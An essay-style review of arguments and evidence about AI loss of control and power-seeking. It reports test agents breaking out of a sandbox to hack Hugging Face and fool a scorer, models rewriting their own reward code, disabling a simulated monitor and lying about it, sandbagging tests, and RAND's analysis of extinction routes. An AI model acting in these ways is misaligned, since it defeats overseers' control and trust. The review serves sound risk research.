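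Grace expects *d* to shrink as systems learn from more examples. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because a future designed without one component, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. In reply, Grace compares human values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators that have learned from many photographs almost never do. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its real values could be almost anything.

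In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving a machine some humanlike values is not the same as giving it all human values at a low weight. In their view, people would flourish only if the AI's most preferred achievable outcome included flourishing people. An AI that valued friendly conversation, for example, might prefer conversations between programs, which don't need food or sleep.

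The comparison with faces also has a limit. A program can generate typical faces very well, but one that searches for the image a face detector scores highest may find a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. The harder a system searches for the outcome it values most, the more a small error in its values can matter. So slightly wrong values are much less worrying if Grace is also right that AI systems will be only weakly goal-directed.

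### Whether understanding people is enough

Many of the early failures involved programs that had no knowledge of people. A language model has enough of that knowledge to interpret a request for a stack of bricks correctly, rather than as a request to turn a brick upside down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this removes most of the problem for what they call language agents, which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to reason about them. An agent's owner can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" instead of inventing a formula, tell it that keys are only for opening chests, and read its plans before it acts.

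On this basis, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revised Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI of general human ability exists. They cut this to 0.05% on one set of assumptions and 1.9% on a more modest one, though they offer both figures mainly as illustrations.

The obvious worry about language agents is that the underlying language model might have goals of its own. Proponents of these agents reply that nobody tells the model that its answers are steering an agent, so it has no reason to slant them. They add that the model doesn't learn while the agent is running, so it could carry out a long scheme only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it. They admit that language agents may be worse than other systems at tasks that need practice, which would encourage companies to go back to training with rewards.

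MIRI's more basic reply is that understanding human values is not the same as holding them. A con artist may understand very well what a victim cares about. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this distinction but gives a reason for some optimism. Today's systems learn from human writing at the start of training, so they have to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes these ideas more likely to shape what the systems later pursue. The orthogonality thesis does not contradict this, since it leaves open which goals are likely.

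### A review of the experiments

Arguments of this kind cannot settle how real AI systems behave. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the experimental evidence and grades its quality. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The review identifies eight properties that writers on the subject consider necessary for loss of control and assesses 19 studies that tested them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there are 25 assessments.

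Three of the reviewers marked each assessment separately for three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a model that recognises a test may simply have seen the questions during training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

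The possible marks were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". If a study received one "insufficient", the reviewers called its finding speculative. If most of its marks were "proceed with caution", they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study had found. They used "highly" instead of "weakly" only if most of the marks were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property and worked out how stricter or more generous markers might have changed the verdicts.

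| Property | Findings for / against | Verdict | Range from strict to generous marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning without help) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
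| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

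Their overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", describes the general state of the evidence. They did not calculate a combined score, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties work together.

The evidence was better for reward hacking than for goal misgeneralisation. In one study, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the code that set their own reward, although nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The assessment of goal misgeneralisation is based on a single study, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in it may have been random or inconsistent.

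Strategic deception had the most support, but in most of the experiments the researchers had strongly prompted or guided the model. The tests of self-preservation had a similar weakness. One of them put 16 leading models in an invented crisis where only a harmful act would protect the model's goal, so a model might have acted badly because it was solving the puzzle or playing a part. Uuk and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that work on scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into apes' use of sign language.

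"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. It is not a probability, and a risk can be high even when the evidence for it is poor. No study in the review had high external validity, which may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. Researchers can't, for example, give an AI system a real chance to take over a power grid to see whether it would.

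The review covers models released up to mid-2025, more than a year before it appeared. Findings that models lack an ability go out of date especially quickly, because the next model may have it. The choice of studies, on the other hand, could have made the evidence look stronger than it is, since Uuk and colleagues favoured influential papers, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They point out that even this selection produced nothing stronger than "weakly plausible". Several of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a stronger verdict would have suited their employer better.

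### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Unlike the behavior in the earlier experiments, it happened outside an invented scenario.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks that each required an agent to use one specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

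OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

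The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated scorer so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to work out the codes without solving the tasks. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each code and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the codes and received full marks.

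Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, 97 of these agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Helping other agents was a motive for 21, and none of the listed motives was a wish to harm people or to control OpenAI. The investigators sorted the motives using GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model whose copies had taken part in the attack, and did not have time to check the results carefully. They also could not question the research model.

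The agents generally knew that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another recognised the same limit but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though a few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, and another vetoed the idea as manipulative.

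This counts against the argument in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, because the agents had clear instructions in English, understood them and broke them. The paper did warn, however, that companies might return to training with rewards, and OpenAI had used such training on the research model. The agents' readable reasoning also let the investigators reconstruct the motives.

OpenAI's own explanation involves something like both training failures. It found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training rewarded this cheating, and the company writes that this may have made the model more inclined to cheat in later tests. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. A habit learned on shared tasks seems to have spread to tasks that the agents were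 meant to do alone. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, so these explanations rest on OpenAI's account.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 100 times when the model ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT. So the behaviour depends heavily on a model's circumstances, and developers can make it much rarer without retraining. But a company that runs many agents may still see many cases. If half of 20,000 agents would otherwise have misbehaved, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100.

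Experts disagreed about what to call the incident. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that the AI had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both spoke in July, before investigators had established that the agents were after the scorer. Woodward is right that the agents showed no sign of malice, but misalignment doesn't require it. The agents pursued something OpenAI had not asked for, and their instructions had ruled out any method except the specified weakness.

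Sceptics can still say that the agents were just trying too hard to pass a test. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay by one of the investigators. That explanation accounts for most of what happened, but not all. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and several ended their own runs early as a result. Others tried to make the group generally more capable, with no clear idea of how that would help them pass. These agents also don't look much like Grace's tidying robot, since they kept looking for new routes when the expected ones failed.

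Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she thinks could eventually lead to a takeover. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra also called for industry-wide minimum standards to remove models' motive to cheat on tests.

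Cotra's 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement. The incident is strong evidence that capable AI systems can knowingly pursue goals their makers did not intend, in large numbers and for days at a time. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because nearly everything the agents pursued was related to passing a test. For Cotra's forecast to come true, later agents would need goals that outlasted their tasks, or some reason to seek control whatever their goals were.

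## Why many different goals could lead to seeking power

An AI might have a reason to seek control whatever its goals were, because most goals are easier to reach with money, equipment and the freedom to keep working. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for almost any final goal. If it is true, people can predict part of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

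### Chess robots and paperclips

In *Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. In a talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that without very careful design, a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he explained that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

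Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

The best-known illustration, also Bostrom's, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has nothing against people, but they might turn it off or give it another goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a use for all the matter and energy it can get, including what people need to live. A modest goal might not prevent this. An AI whose goal was to make just 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made 32, and then to check again. Each check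 would achieve less than the one before, but if checking used up nothing that mattered to the AI, it would have no reason to stop.

Bostrom attaches conditions that popular versions of the argument often leave out. Acquiring intelligence, technology or resources takes effort, and an agent may not find them worth it. He gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock and no longer needs to swim. An agent might also change its own goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. His most dramatic predictions, such as the colonisation of space, concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He admits that nobody fully understands how the reasoning would change for an AI that might face others like itself.

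Philosophers have also questioned the instrumental convergence thesis more directly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis relies on some account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts do not support the version that implies AI would be dangerous.

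### Counting outcomes

It might be possible to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose freely among three others. If we know nothing about its preferences, we can treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a three in four chance that the agent does best by staying on, even if it has no fear of death.

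If staying on keeps n outcomes open, the share is n/(n + 1).

| Outcomes open to an agent that stays on | Share of rankings in which it does best to stay on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% |

This simplified example assumes that staying on has no downside for the agent and that nobody opposes it. It also gives the agent random preferences, whereas a real AI gets its preferences from training. The share also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Splitting A into two slightly different versions would raise the share to 80% without changing anything important in the agent's situation.

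### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error. Such a process has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, discounted at γ.

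They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, this is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

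"Most" in the theorem refers to the ways of shuffling a given reward function's rewards among the states. For example, an agent that receives 3 for shutdown, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would prefer to shut down, but 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling those four numbers put the 3 somewhere else. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The proof requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller one, with the same possibilities under different names. Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run.

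"At least half" is a weak guarantee. Turner's follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised it to at least three-quarters in a small example with a shutdown state. In the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach a huge number of positions, the paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

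The theorem does not follow from its definition of power alone. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path keeps three final outcomes within reach and the other leads straight to two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two outcomes. With random rewards, only a third of agents would take the first path.

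The mathematics covers agents that always act optimally, in a finite world, with full knowledge of the state they are in. Real AI systems do not meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some reward functions far more likely than others.

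Turner later decided that this last problem was serious, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) criticises arguments that training will probably produce an AI system with some property because so many possible systems have it. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks can only memorise their training examples. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to most other sums, but the network learned to add because training strongly favours some functions over others. Turner now sees little evidence that language models will become an existential risk by themselves, and worries more about people who instruct AI agents to carry out very large projects.

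### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sets aside the reward functions and asks whether any general claim about seeking power still holds. An agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it considers that outcome, and always chooses the branch with the highest expected utility. A "random agent" is one about which nobody knows anything, which here means that any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same numbers in another order, no assignment is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

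Tarsney considers an agent more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. For example, an agent that can give outcome A any probability from 10% to 90% has more power than one limited to probabilities between 40% and 60%. The table shows four ways to make "wider" precise and what a random agent does in each case.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if an agent at X can achieve … | A random agent chooses X … |
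|---|---|
| everything it could achieve at Y, and more | more often than Y |
| everything it could achieve at Y, with room to improve on it for any goal | almost certainly |
| the same range as at Y with some outcomes swapped, and more | at least as often as Y |
| the same range as at Y with some outcomes swapped, and room to improve on it for any goal | more often than Y |

Several items on Bostrom's list fit these definitions fairly well. An agent that survives can usually bring about the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can still follow any plan it had before. Money and computing power may help with whatever the agent decides to do. Tarsney also proves that if a position would allow an improvement by the standards of any goal, every agent that cares about anything would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

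But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option 1 lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half and leaves the others at one-sixth each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth is certain of a good result under Option 1, but has only a five-sixths chance under Option 2. An agent that wants just one outcome has a one-third chance under Option 1 and a half under Option 2. Nobody can predict which option a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

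Prediction improves again when absolute power is within reach. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If a future AI had a good chance of gaining it, most goals would give the AI a reason to try, unless the drawbacks of trying were too great or it expected to do very well anyway. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power, instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting how an AI will behave.

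The best reply to Tarsney's positive results is that nobody will build a random agent. Developers can train a system to dislike taking control, but Tarsney's model leaves out preferences about the agent's own actions. Tarsney answers that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it dislikes power rather than wants it. That is right for a random agent, but a company that has trained a system for months knows a good deal about it. Tarsney accepts that actual AI systems may have goals that make them uninterested in power.

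### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow begins with a gap in Bostrom's definition: a rational agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow has no plan to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and invent new technology, because that would delay the milk.

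Gallow then samples an AI's desires at random and asks what it would do. For any two one-off actions, however the situation is set up, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the example with four outcomes, the 75% would therefore fall to 50% if staying on led to A, B or C by chance. It was higher only because the agent could choose among them later.

When later choices are included, Gallow finds that an AI with random desires leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards paths that offer more choices later. For example, a game might offer a different prize each day and end when the player takes one. If there are ten prizes and players' desires are random, only one player in ten would want the first prize most, so the other nine would wait.

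More choices do not always mean more safety. Suppose an AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Playing roulette leads to more choices later, so an AI with random desires would usually play. Getting rid of humanity might also leave an AI with fewer choices, because people's actions keep creating new decisions for it. The tendency may also be small. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these tendencies come nowhere near showing that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

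Gallow also warns that it is easy to prove power useful if power is defined as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Birthday candles would be useful in the same sense if an agent could get them without giving anything up, but nobody expects superintelligent robots to collect them. Tarsney's result about risk partly answers this warning, since it shows that agents would give something up for greater power.

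Another reply is that the desires Gallow samples are much more complex than commercial goals. They assign a separate value to every complete way the world could go, including what the AI itself does along the way. For an AI that a company builds to increase sales, most facts about the world matter only as far as they affect sales, and more money, data and computing power would usually help. Gallow's results are therefore a strong objection to predicting catastrophe while knowing nothing about an AI's goals, but a weaker one to predictions based on the goals companies are likely to choose.

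### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that advocates of the danger argument often run together:

1. Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

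He thinks the argument fails at both steps between these claims. Against the first, he argues that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Against the second, he argues that nearly everyone pursues some money or influence, but very few people pursue control of the world, and most would not want it. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries, which seek power but do not always destroy their rivals, partly because they may care a little about their rivals' people.

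An advocate could answer that a misaligned AI would lack these scruples. Thorstad replies, much as Grace does, that slightly wrong values can be harmless. An AI might, for example, care a little too much about people drinking green tea. The danger argument requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values something else so strongly that the harm hardly counts. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong in systems that understand human morality. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

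This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question is a poor guide to what it will do during a long task. The Hugging Face agents, for instance, knowingly broke their instructions. But they sacrificed much less than humanity's future, and their behaviour does not show that they would have sacrificed that future for a larger prize.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it supports a different claim from the one the danger argument needs. Avoiding shutdown would help an AI that was already trying to disempower people, but a tendency to avoid shutdown does not show that an AI would try to disempower them. An agent could want to stay on to help people or save the whales.

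For his next objection, he imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. If real agents would go, designers could make them harmless by building a Dreamland. If they would instead see that its states are all much the same and stay away, then counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour, and the argument about shutdown relies on counting states too. A defender can reply that only differences the agent cares about should count. That seems right, but applying it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

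The third objection is that the share of shuffled rewards that favour power is weak evidence of whether an AI trained with reasonable care would seek it. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided this by luck, because his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

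These are good objections to a proof from random goals, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument less. Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. If thousands of companies run capable agents, a small share of badly trained ones might be enough. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about. Carlsmith still has to show that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and for that he needs evidence about training that the theorems do not provide.

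### Whether only evolved creatures want to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun object that this idea projects human nature onto machines. They argue that people want to dominate one another because evolution favoured ancestors who competed successfully for food, mates and rank, and that engineers can build intelligence without that ambition. LeCun made this case in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Turner and colleagues set out to answer the objection, and cite both LeCun and Pinker among the critics who raise it.

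Bostrom agrees with much of this. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about survival, reputation or rivals for their own sake, and he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a human urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because they would otherwise get into trouble that interfered with their other plans. An AI could resist shutdown for a similar reason. The examples above involve no ambition or evolutionary history, yet staying on is still the better choice for most preferences.

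So Pinker and LeCun have a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself produces a desire for power, but not to the argument that power is useful for many different goals. Their point does suggest that an AI's interest in power could be much easier to satisfy than a dictator's. Someone who enjoys ruling may never have enough power, while a machine that seeks it only as a means has no use for more once its goal is secure, or once seeking more would hurt that goal more than help it. But evolution also gave people sympathy, loyalty and a wish for others to think well of them, and a machine without our desire for rank might lack those restraints too.

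### What the danger argument needs

The version of the thesis that survives these objections is that an agent planning towards some result in the world will often have a reason to stay in operation, keep its options open and control whatever affects the result. How strong that reason is depends on the agent's goals and circumstances, and its other goals may outweigh it. When the agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the reason becomes strong for a much wider range of goals.

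To get from there to an existential catastrophe, the argument requires at least one very capable system with goals that extend beyond a limited task and that more power would keep helping it achieve. The system must also care too little about people, or about the limits they set, to hold back. Its gain in power must come at humanity's expense, which isn't true of every gain in power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so obliging that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so they all have complete power over the order at once. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way cannot share control like this. Finally, the system must expect to do better by trying to take power than by cooperating, given the obstacles. Calculations with random goals cannot show that a real system will meet these conditions, because the conditions depend on how people train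 it and what they allow it to control.

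## What an AI would need in order to overcome humanity

An AI system with a reason to seek power would still have to take it from the people who hold it. What it would need depends on whether it aimed to kill everyone or to govern them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have studied whether an AI could kill everyone.

### RAND's three cases

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The scientist, engineer and mathematician who wrote it thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains that they then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone,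 not whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left survivors.

Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis best. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The team found that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The report still treats it as a serious risk that an AI could start a nuclear war by deceiving the people who can order a launch or by gaining control of nuclear systems without permission.

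The team found an engineered pandemic harder to dismiss and judged it a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

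The third case was deliberately changing the climate with manufactured greenhouse gases, which can be far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of the manufactured gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. An AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors stopping it.

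Two of the three cases therefore left extinction possible, which is less reassuring than the hypothesis. Vermeer's own summary is that killing everyone would be very hard but not completely out of the question. The team found that an AI would need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
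3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep running without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail. However, a single advance could allow an AI to meet several of these conditions. For instance, an AI that was very good at persuasion could get people to conceal its plans and give it access to machinery. Suppose an AI had a one-in-ten chance of meeting each condition. If the chances were unrelated, it would have a one-in-10,000 chance of meeting all four. If the same advance brought all four together, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

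Someone might also supply the first condition on purpose. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer doesn't want developers to stop, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He instead favors cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, which would help whether or not the danger came from AI.

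### Winning control first

RAND's researchers considered a hypothetical AI that has to kill people who are still free to fight back, and they assessed each of its weapons separately. Critics of the study object that an AI would do better to take control first. Once nobody could stop it, it would no longer have to hide, and it could combine methods, order some people to act against others, or take centuries to kill everyone. Communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic would no longer be safe once the AI searched for them.

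Taking control need not involve many deaths. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. This is good evidence that a country may submit long before most of its people are dead, but Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could threaten to bomb other cities. An AI would have to acquire comparable power. It might use stolen or earned money to hire people who might never learn whom they were working for, but this would give it far less power than an army.

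Critics also point out that RAND considered only three methods, and a superintelligence might think of others. This limits what the study can rule out, but it adds little to the case for danger, because nobody can judge how difficult an unknown method would be.

If an AI took control first, it could decide later whether to wipe out humanity, so the important obstacles would be those between the AI and control. The critics still have to explain why an AI that had won would kill everyone. As long as it needed workers, it would have a reason to keep people alive.

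Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, which need not involve a disaster. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some experts use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Someone who cites RAND against a forecast of doom may therefore be answering a claim the forecaster never made.

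### What AI systems could do in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, covers the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concentrate on cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They think the AI would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a position that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how important the systems around the AI are, what it can access, and what its operators allow it to do. The same model is more dangerous running part of an energy grid than answering questions on a computer with no internet connection.

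The abilities they list for an AI include planning and acting alone, deceiving people, working out what others believe, understanding its own situation, avoiding oversight, persuading people, and keeping copies of itself running. Early in the year, AI systems showed some of these in basic form. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitor and then made false statements about it. Others scored worse than usual on ability tests when they learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

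Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that no current system could cause a loss of control. AI agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, but on longer ones they lost track of their progress or got stuck at unexpected obstacles. Models that misbehaved in experiments usually failed in basic ways, or researchers caught them. A loss of control would also require an AI to combine several of these abilities over a long period and outside the laboratory.

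Part of that assessment was out of date by the summer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept a joint operation going for days and found new routes when the first ones failed. An attempt to take power might have to last for months or years, and most of those agents were only trying to get a better test result. But the February report's heading "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible" now needs more qualification.

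AI models have improved even more clearly at hacking. In April the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and its design followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

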